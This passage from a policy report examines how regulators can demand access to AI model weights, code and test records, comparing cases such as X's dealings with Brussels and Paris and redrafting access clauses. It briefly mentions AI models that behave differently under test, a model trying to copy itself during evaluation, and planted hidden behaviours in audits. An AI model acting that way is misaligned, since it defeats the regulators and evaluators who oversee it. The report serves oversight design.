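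Regulation AT is weak evidence for any of the four purposes, because the new power never came into force. It counts against the idea that demanding code is an easy way to send a political signal. The agency made powerful enemies, held a public meeting, rewrote its proposal and then publicly abandoned the idea. The EU's power is more secure, since a vote within the Commission cannot repeal Article 92. But the word "weights" appears only in the implementing regulation, which a later Commission could amend much more easily than the Act.

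### X, Brussels and Paris

The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission powers over large online platforms that resemble its later powers over AI models. The Commission can request information, inspect premises and order a platform to explain its algorithms and give access to them. It also had more specialists for this work, including a centre in Seville that it opened in 2023 to study how platforms' algorithms behave.

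The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023. On 17 January 2025, it made three demands about the recommender system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. EU Reporter's *Commission addresses additional investigatory measures to X in the ongoing proceedings* reproduces the announcement. X had to provide internal documents about the system and any recent changes by 15 February, and keep documents about future changes until the end of the year. X also had to give the Commission access to some of its commercial APIs, so that officials could check for themselves how posts spread and how X moderated them.

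The Commission did not demand the recommender's source code in any of the three. It first asked for documents and an outside view of the system, as one would expect from an agency that planned to use what it asked for. The order to keep documents was also sensible, because a platform can change its algorithm at any time and an inspector who arrives six months late may find a different one.

By the following summer, the demands had produced no published finding about the recommender. The Commission extended that part of the investigation in January 2026, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* adds that the extension covered X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, the AI model made by its sister company xAI. At least some of the documents X had to produce in early 2025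 therefore described a system it was going to replace. In July 2026, AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reported that the Commission had not fully completed its 2023 investigation.

The Commission did fine X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches: a misleading blue "verified" badge, a poor public database of advertisements, and a failure to give researchers access to public data (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Officials could establish these largely by using the site and reading its terms.

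That fine led X to relabel its badges from "verified" to "premium" and to promise a better advertising database and free access to public data for eligible researchers, with an independent audit to check the changes. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 even though a board of national regulators had judged it insufficient because of its audit arrangements. X is still challenging the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the challenge.

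The Commission may have learned a lot from the recommender documents and may still be building its case. Fabbri (2026) notes in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission presumes the evidence it collects should stay secret. It did not even publish its decision against X, which became public only when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

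The Commission can act against a recommender system when it has a case. On 6 November 2026, it told TikTok to change its feed over a "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed keeps serving more of the same harmful material (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Investigators can observe this effect with test accounts, much as the West Virginia researchers observed exhaust fumes.

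French prosecutors asked X for much more. According to X's account in The Irish Times' *X slams French criminal probe over alleged algorithm manipulation* (2025), they wanted access to its recommendation algorithm and data about every post on the platform. They had begun investigating in January 2025, after a member of parliament and a senior official alleged that X was interfering in French politics. They sent X the formal request on 19 July, and X refused two days later. It called the investigation politically motivated and, according to ThePrint, said it had a legal right to refuse. It also complained that the experts who would study the algorithm were hostile to it, although one of the people it named denied being involved.

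Refusing such a request can lead to anything from a fine to a charge of obstruction, according to Dawn's *X says it won't cooperate with politically motivated French probe* (2025). The prosecutors instead widened the investigation, which by February 2026 also covered child abuse images and sexual deepfakes made with Grok, according to PBS's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*. That month, they searched X's offices in Paris and asked Elon Musk, its owner, and Linda Yaccarino, its former chief executive, to attend voluntary interviews in April. DW reported that Musk did not attend.

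On 7 May, the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who have stronger powers. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that the prosecutors had asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. If they ignored a summons, a warrant would also place them under formal investigation. In late August, Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor in charge of the cybercrime section, was making the same call in a forthcoming book, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

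More than a year after the request, there was no report that France had obtained the algorithm. X has faced consequences, but the deepfakes explain much of what happened to it in 2026, so it's hard to say how much was due to its refusal. The case suggests that even a threat of criminal charges may not secure access to an algorithm when the owner is very rich, lives abroad and sees political advantage in a fight. The prosecutors also asked for nearly everything at once, which made it easy for X to present its refusal as a defence of its users.

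The comparison with Brussels is imperfect because a criminal suspect has rights that a supervised company lacks. X also publicly refused the French demand but none of the Commission's three. That may be because the Commission's smaller requests were easier to accept, or because X had more to lose from EU fines.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Power | Capacity | Used? | Effect | Purpose it supports |
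|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, UK | No statute; government influence over sales | High, with one company to study | Yes, for about a decade | Hundreds of flaws found, slow repairs, "limited assurance" | Inspection |
| Volkswagen, US | Approval needed before sale | High for emissions tests; no code read | Yes, approval withheld | Admission of cheating | Leverage |
| Regulation AT, US | Source code without a subpoena, proposed only | Never tested | No | Withdrawal after four and a half years | None clearly |
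| X, EU | Documents, APIs and fines | Fairly high | Yes | No published recommender finding by July 2026; changes after a fine for other breaches | Leverage, from the fine |
| X, France | Criminal investigation | Outside experts, never tested | Yes, but X refused | Search, summonses and a judicial investigation; no reported access | None so far |

No case gives much evidence of deterrence. That may be partly because a company that behaved well for fear of inspection would never have made the news.

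### Why weights are harder to inspect than code

The Banbury specialists could count and locate 70 copies of OpenSSL. They could also show Huawei's engineers an unsafe line of code, which the engineers could then replace. Model weights have no lines of code that can be checked and fixed this way. Even a good method for studying activations gives only evidence that a model has some tendency, and the provider's specialists may interpret that evidence differently.

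Somebody deliberately wrote the logic in Volkswagen's software that recognised a test, and American regulators got an admission because people at the company knew about it. An AI model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone at its provider intending it or knowing about it. Under the same pressure, the provider could hand over its logs and test results but could not admit to behaviour it had not discovered, which limits what the AI Office can hope to get from a threat.

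In 2023, X published a large part of its recommender's source code, but not the trained models or the data behind them. Readers could see which signals the system used, such as likes and replies, but could not reproduce how it would rank a particular post for a particular user. A recommender built around Grok presumably relies even more on weights to rank posts. An authority that asks for "the algorithm" of such a system and receives only source code may get little of what it wanted.

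In one respect, weights are easier to inspect than Huawei's code, because nobody has to compile them. An evaluator can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights file and check that it matches the fingerprint of the file on the provider's servers. Providers often compress weights to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint, so the evaluator would have to examine the compressed version too. Even so, this is far simpler than working through Huawei's build process, provided the evaluator can see which file the servers load.

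Volkswagen was caught by comparing its cars' emissions in official tests with their emissions in ordinary use. Evaluators can compare a model's behaviour in the same way without access to its weights, but it is hard to know what to measure. The West Virginia researchers had a legal limit for nitrogen oxides and a portable instrument to measure them, while an evaluator looking for a model's dangerous tendencies has no equivalent of either.

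## How access powers should be drafted

Legislators have to decide what the agency will use an access power for before they can draft it well. If they want leverage, they need a credible threat to use the power and an easy way for a provider to avoid its use. If they want inspection, the agency's budget will matter more than the law's wording. A single law can serve several purposes, but some of its clauses will then work against each other.

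### What each purpose requires

To create leverage, the law should state the consequences of refusal, set a short deadline and name a smaller step that settles the matter. The smaller step is the easiest to forget. In the earlier bargaining example, a provider refused to spend €5 million on hosted access because doing so only cut the chance of a formal demand for weights from 4 percent to 2. If the law ruled out a formal demand on the same question for a year after a completed hosted test, the chance would fall to zero and the provider would avoid an expected loss of €8 million. Exceptions for new evidence might leave a 1 percent chance, but the provider would still avoid an expected loss of €6 million, which is more than the access costs, and should accept.

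Deadlines should be fairly firm too. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, a provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm its investigation. That is reasonable, but a law could also cap the total extension at, say, two weeks.

Deterrence requires checks that a provider cannot predict. Suppose an agency can examine 8 of 36 important models a year, the figures used earlier for the AI Office, and chooses 4 of the 8 by lot. A provider with three models has about a 30 percent chance that the lot will select at least one, even if it has aroused no suspicion. The agency can use its other four inspections on models it has reason to worry about.

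Such a lottery would fit awkwardly under Article 92. The article's compliance ground applies only when the provider's documents are insufficient. Its other ground is investigating systemic risk, and a provider could object that a random draw has nothing to do with that. Legislators who want random checks should therefore add a separate ground for them.

Access powers should also require providers to keep old versions of their models. The Commission has at least five years to impose a fine, and its tools may be much better in 2029 than in 2026, but it can use them on a 2026 model only if that model still exists. The implementing regulation does not require providers to keep old versions. Storage is cheap, but guarding many old versions costs more, especially early ones without safeguards, so the duty should probably cover only released versions and those the provider's own staff used widely.

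A small agency can keep outside experts on retainer, which also makes it harder for providers to guess how skilled the agency is. Eight specialists working 20 days each at €1,000 a day would cost €160,000 a year.

If the purpose is direct inspection, the regulator should have funding, premises and methods in place before the power applies. A delayed start helps only if the regulator uses the time to prepare. The EU left more than two years between passing the AI Act and enforcing it against general-purpose models, yet the AI Office still began with only about 40 people in its safety unit.

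Some legislators will want the power mainly as a political signal, perhaps for good reasons, such as encouraging other governments to act. To keep that signal from misleading people, the law could forbid providers from advertising an inspection as official approval and require the agency to state each year how thorough its inspections were. The Huawei oversight board did something similar when it told British ministers that it could give only limited assurance.

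### What American legislators have proposed

The closest American counterpart to Article 92 is U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, to provide materials "necessary to carry out the program", which may include the code, the training data and "model weights or other adjustable parameters". Nobody could release a covered model without complying, and violations would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day.

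The EU power in Article 92 covers only models on the EU market. The U.S. Congress bill avoids this weakness by defining a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run for a covered system meant for commercial use. The Secretary of Energy could therefore ask about a model that had not left the laboratory, where the break-ins of 2026 began.

But the text has gaps. It sets no deadline for answering a request, so it is unclear when the fine would start. It provides no money and no rules for storing weights. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, although the AI Office took about 20 months to fill the post of lead scientific adviser. The word "necessary" is also a weak limit, because the programme's tasks include developing options for government oversight of superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization", and that could require a great deal of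 information.

In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, welcomed the bill as a way for the government to keep track of a fast-moving field. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason (2025). Both descriptions are fair, because a department that can ask for anything and stop a release until it gets it will know a lot, but it can also delay a model without finding fault with it.

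Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, shows no progress since the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. By late 2026, legislators had turned to other designs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Law or bill | Main requirement | Who examines the models | Status in early December 2026 |
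|---|---|---|---|
| Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755 (EU) | Access on demand, which may include source code and weights | AI Office or its experts | In force, no reported use |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Code, training data and weights on request | Energy Department | In committee |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Testing before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
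| MONITOR Act (US) | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Introduced on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (US) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Proposed revision of a July bill |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Annual audits from 2028 | Independent auditors | Signed in July |

Three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would add safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Its most distinctive feature is that evaluators would work inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement and cites the Pentagon's practice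 of stationing staff in its contractors' factories to watch the work as it happens.

A resident evaluator can see things that weights do not contain, such as a failed test that nobody wrote up. If about five companies each had six evaluators, the government would need about 30 people, nearly as many as the AI Office's whole safety unit. Evaluators might also become too friendly with the engineers they sit beside, so the law should require them to rotate between companies every year or two.

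Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The delay would at least give the regulator time to recruit, and the Commerce Secretary could still issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. That exception is sensible because stopping a model after a serious incident takes much less preparation than finding a hidden fault in one.

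Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a model is released. The Volkswagen case shows why this gives an agency leverage, since it can keep a product off the market by doing nothing. The most important part of such a law is the rule for when the agency runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a different federal framework under which developers could release a model if the government's evaluation was late. That rule restrains developers only if the agency has the capacity to finish its evaluations on time. If late evaluations block release instead, a shortage of staff produces a queue. An agency that can examine 8 of 36 models a year would have 28 waiting after the first year, and would soon be under strong pressure to approve models it had barely examined.

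Private evaluators could shorten the queue. Illinois, like California and New York, has built its oversight of frontier AI around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to add annual independent audits. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and dozens of allies asked the Senate to make audits mandatory nationwide. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

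Audits let a government with few specialists get deep checks without taking any weights itself. However, an auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient, and someone in government still has to judge the audit's quality. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five frontier companies. Private auditors still look like the better choice for a state like Illinois, which would have to compete with Washington for the same few specialists.

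A lighter option is to make the developer prove that it is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary request such proof. An agency needs far fewer people to find flaws in a company's argument than to test the model from scratch. But it would struggle to notice what the company left out, so this power works best alongside occasional inspections.

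All the federal bills will lapse if Congress has not passed them by early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### An open list or a closed one

The EU regulation has an open list of the kinds of access the Commission may request. The Act's history supports this approach, because the legislators of 2023 named source code and left out weights. A closed list written today might leave out whatever matters most in 2030, and a provider could redesign its systems so that the important part fell outside it.

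A provider facing an open list cannot know what to prepare for or what to protect. Its lawyers will also dispute each new kind of demand, so the agency may gain less time than it hoped. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains a compromise for a different term, "advanced AI system". The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. This gives elected legislators control but makes an urgent update almost impossible.

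Dividing the list by risk seems better. An open list does little harm while the model stays on the provider's machines, because an unnecessary request usually wastes some engineering time at worst. Requests for anything to leave those machines should be limited to a closed list that only the legislature can extend.

### Hosted access as the default

If hosted access is the default, a law needs to say when the agency may take a copy of the weights. The case for a copy seems strong when the agency has evidence that the provider has tampered with the test server, or when the provider is about to collapse and delete the model. Wanting to test at a more convenient time should not be enough. The agency also doesn't need a special power over weights the provider has already published.

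The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no such default. It requires developers to "provide to the Secretary" what the programme needs, which sounds more like a transfer than the EU wording does. The Energy Department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and is one of the few civilian bodies that might be able to store weights safely, so it would be risky for other agencies to copy this clause.

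The main argument against requiring proof of need is that a provider can use the requirement to delay. It may deny tampering, demand to see the evidence and carry on tampering in the meantime. A judge could decide such disputes within ten working days, after ordering the provider to preserve the model. Involving a judge slows the process somewhat, but the trading firms that fought Regulation AT objected most to losing the chance to go before a judge.

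As a middle option, the agency can bring its own computer to the provider's premises, load the weights there under both sides' supervision, and wipe the machine before leaving. This gives the agency control of the test without storing a copy in its own offices. It would resolve most doubts about the provider's servers, although the largest models need so many expensive chips that the agency could not do it often.

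### A purpose and a method in writing

When the Commission requests access, EU law already requires it to state its purpose and reasons and to specify the technical means, but not to describe how evaluators will use that access. Requiring an agency to set out its method in writing would show early whether it can use what it asks for. Officials who had to write down what they needed the weights for would sometimes find that logs or an API would be enough. A written method would also help the agency defend its demand in court.

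But a provider that knows the method can prepare for the test, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on emissions tests. The two aims are compatible if different people see different documents. The provider would get the general question, the list of components and the deadline. A judge or an independent reviewer would get the full method, sealed and dated before the test began, and could later compare it with what the evaluators did.

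BSA worries that once a provider switches off its logs, it cannot check whether evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose. The sealed method would help with this if evaluators also kept an encrypted log that the reviewer could open after a complaint or a suspected leak. The provider would learn nothing about the tests, and a dishonest evaluator would know that the reviewer might read the log.

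Evaluators also need some freedom to investigate unexpected dangers. If they are testing whether a model will help with biological weapons and notice that it is trying to copy itself, they should not have to stop and wait for a new form. The law could let them investigate for a few days while the agency amends its method.

### Security rules that bind the agency

Laws tend to describe the provider's duties in more detail than the agency's. The European Commission's regulation requires the Commission to check an outside expert's security protocols but does not specify what they must contain. Rules for protecting weights should be at least as precise as the same regulation's rules for confidential documents. When a provider under investigation wants to see other companies' confidential documents, only named outside lawyers and experts may look at them, sometimes only at the Commission's premises.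 If one of these people goes to work for the provider within three years of the investigation's end, both that person and the provider must tell the Commission.

A good law would require an outside body to certify the agency's storage before any transfer. It would also set a date for deleting the copy and require the agency to report a suspected leak to the provider within hours. It could also make the government pay for losses caused by its negligence. That might worry finance ministries, but otherwise the provider would bear the cost of a risk it did not choose.

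Detailed security rules can go out of date, and providers can exploit them. If every transfer depended on "adequate" security, every provider would argue that the agency's was inadequate. A certificate could settle the question for a year, unless there was a breach. The details of the standard could stay secret to avoid helping attackers, as long as the companies' security specialists could read them.

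### Public reporting

Neither Article 92 nor the EU regulation requires the Commission to say how often it uses the power. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give each developer a report on its own results and send Congress an analysis of the testing, updated every year, but it does not require anything to be published.

Publishing a count of how often the power is used would help deter violations. American paper mills improved their compliance after regulators fined neighbouring mills, which could happen only because they heard about the fines. Voters could also use the count to see whether the power was more than a signal. The count should separate requests for documents, API tests, work on model internals and transfers of weights, because a single total could make 30 letters look like 30 inspections.

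Agencies have good reason to resist reporting how often they use these powers. A report of zero inspections would show every provider that the threat is weak, and naming a company under investigation could lower its share price before anyone had found a fault. There are so few frontier developers that readers may easily work out which companies anonymous figures refer to. The agency could publish totals every year and name companies only when it closes a case. It would have to accept the embarrassment of occasionally reporting zero, but a threat that works only while the totals are secret is unlikely to last anyway.

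The annual statement of limits needs care for the same reason. "We did not examine the internals of any model this year" is honest and fairly harmless. But a list of the faults that evaluators cannot find would help people cheat, so it belongs in a confidential report to the legislature.

### A review tied to capacity

The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A fixed end date makes legislators reconsider a power they might otherwise forget, but it applies whether or not the agency has learned to use the power. Developers might also wait for the programme to end. The AI Act requires a general evaluation of the AI Office, including its powers and resources, but no power depends on the result.

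A review tied to capacity would measure what the agency can detect. It could use an exercise like AuditBench, in which outsiders plant hidden behaviours in open models and the agency's evaluators try to find them. This would be a better test than counting the agency's demands, because officials might make pointless demands to keep the power. If evaluators find 5 of 20 planted behaviours after three years, legislators can see that the agency needs better methods or that the law should rely more on other checks.

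Opponents of regulation could refuse to fund the agency and then cite its failure as a reason to abolish the power. A failed review should therefore suspend only the power to take copies, which is the most dangerous part and depends most on the agency's own facilities. Hosted access would continue. The government should also have to publish a reply stating what it will spend or why it has decided not to spend anything.

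### Redrafting a bare clause

Suppose a bill contains this sentence:

> The agency may require the model's weights.

A provider could obey the clause and still defeat its purpose. It could take six months to respond, or send last year's version, a compressed copy that behaves a little differently, or a file that runs only with software the provider has kept. If it refused outright, the clause would impose no penalty. Even if it cooperated fully, the agency would hold an enormous secret file and might have no computer able to run it.

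The first repair is to say what the provider must open.

> (1) The agency may require a provider to give it access to any version of a general-purpose AI model that the provider has trained, whether or not the provider has released it. Access may include the weights, the code and tools needed to run the model, and the records of the provider's tests.

This stops the provider from choosing which version to hand over, and it covers an unreleased model that escapes during testing. It also covers much ordinary research, so legislators would probably limit it to models above a certain size. The power as described so far does not limit how much the agency can ask for.

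> (2) In each demand, the agency must name the suspected breach or risk, or state that it chose the model by lot. It must also list the components the test requires. Before issuing the demand, the agency must lodge a sealed description of the test with the reviewing judge.

The agency now has to think before it asks, but it could still carry the weights away.

> (3) The provider must give access on its own machines, where the agency may check the identity of the weights and test them in private. The agency may take a copy only if the judge finds that it cannot answer the question through hosted access and that it holds a current security certificate. The agency must delete the copy within 30 days.

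A provider can still refuse, so the next paragraph sets a fine for refusal. A daily fine set as a share of turnover works better across companies of different sizes than a flat one. At a flat rate of 1 million a day, treating dollars and euros as equal, a company with a turnover of €1 billion would reach the EU's maximum fine in 30 days, while Alphabet, with a turnover of about $400 billion in 2025, would take about 33 years.

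> (4) The provider must give access within ten working days. For each day after that, it must pay 0.01 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. If the provider agrees to a hosted test before the agency issues a demand, and completes the test as agreed, the agency may not issue a demand about the same question and model version for twelve months unless the agency receives new evidence.

The smaller company would pay €100,000 a day and Alphabet about €40 million. Each company's total would reach 3 percent of its turnover after 300 days. The second half of the paragraph contains the promise that makes a bargain worthwhile. This promise conflicts with random checks, because a provider might volunteer for an easy test to escape a hard one. If the promise is limited to "the same question", the agency can still pick the model at random and ask a different question.

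> (5) The provider must keep each released version for five years, and must give the agency a digital fingerprint of its weights on the day of release.

> (6) Each year, the agency must publish the number of demands, refusals and copies taken. If the agency fails an independent test of its ability to analyse models, it may not take copies until it passes one.

The provider in the deterrence example ran a biological weapons test twice and reported only the better result. Under the original sentence, the agency would receive the weights and repeat the test. It might also get a good result, since results vary between honest runs, and it would have no way of knowing about the first run. Under the new clause, it would ask for the test records and find both runs. The wording on records in paragraph 1 is therefore the most useful part of the clause for catching this provider.

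The new clause still does not deal with a provider whose own government forbids it to give access. Charging the daily penalty would punish the provider for obeying the law at home, but a simple exemption would encourage providers to ask their governments for a ban. While a ban lasts, legislators could suspend the penalty and keep the model off their market. The provider would then have a reason to lobby its government for permission to give access, although not if it had never planned to sell the model in that market.
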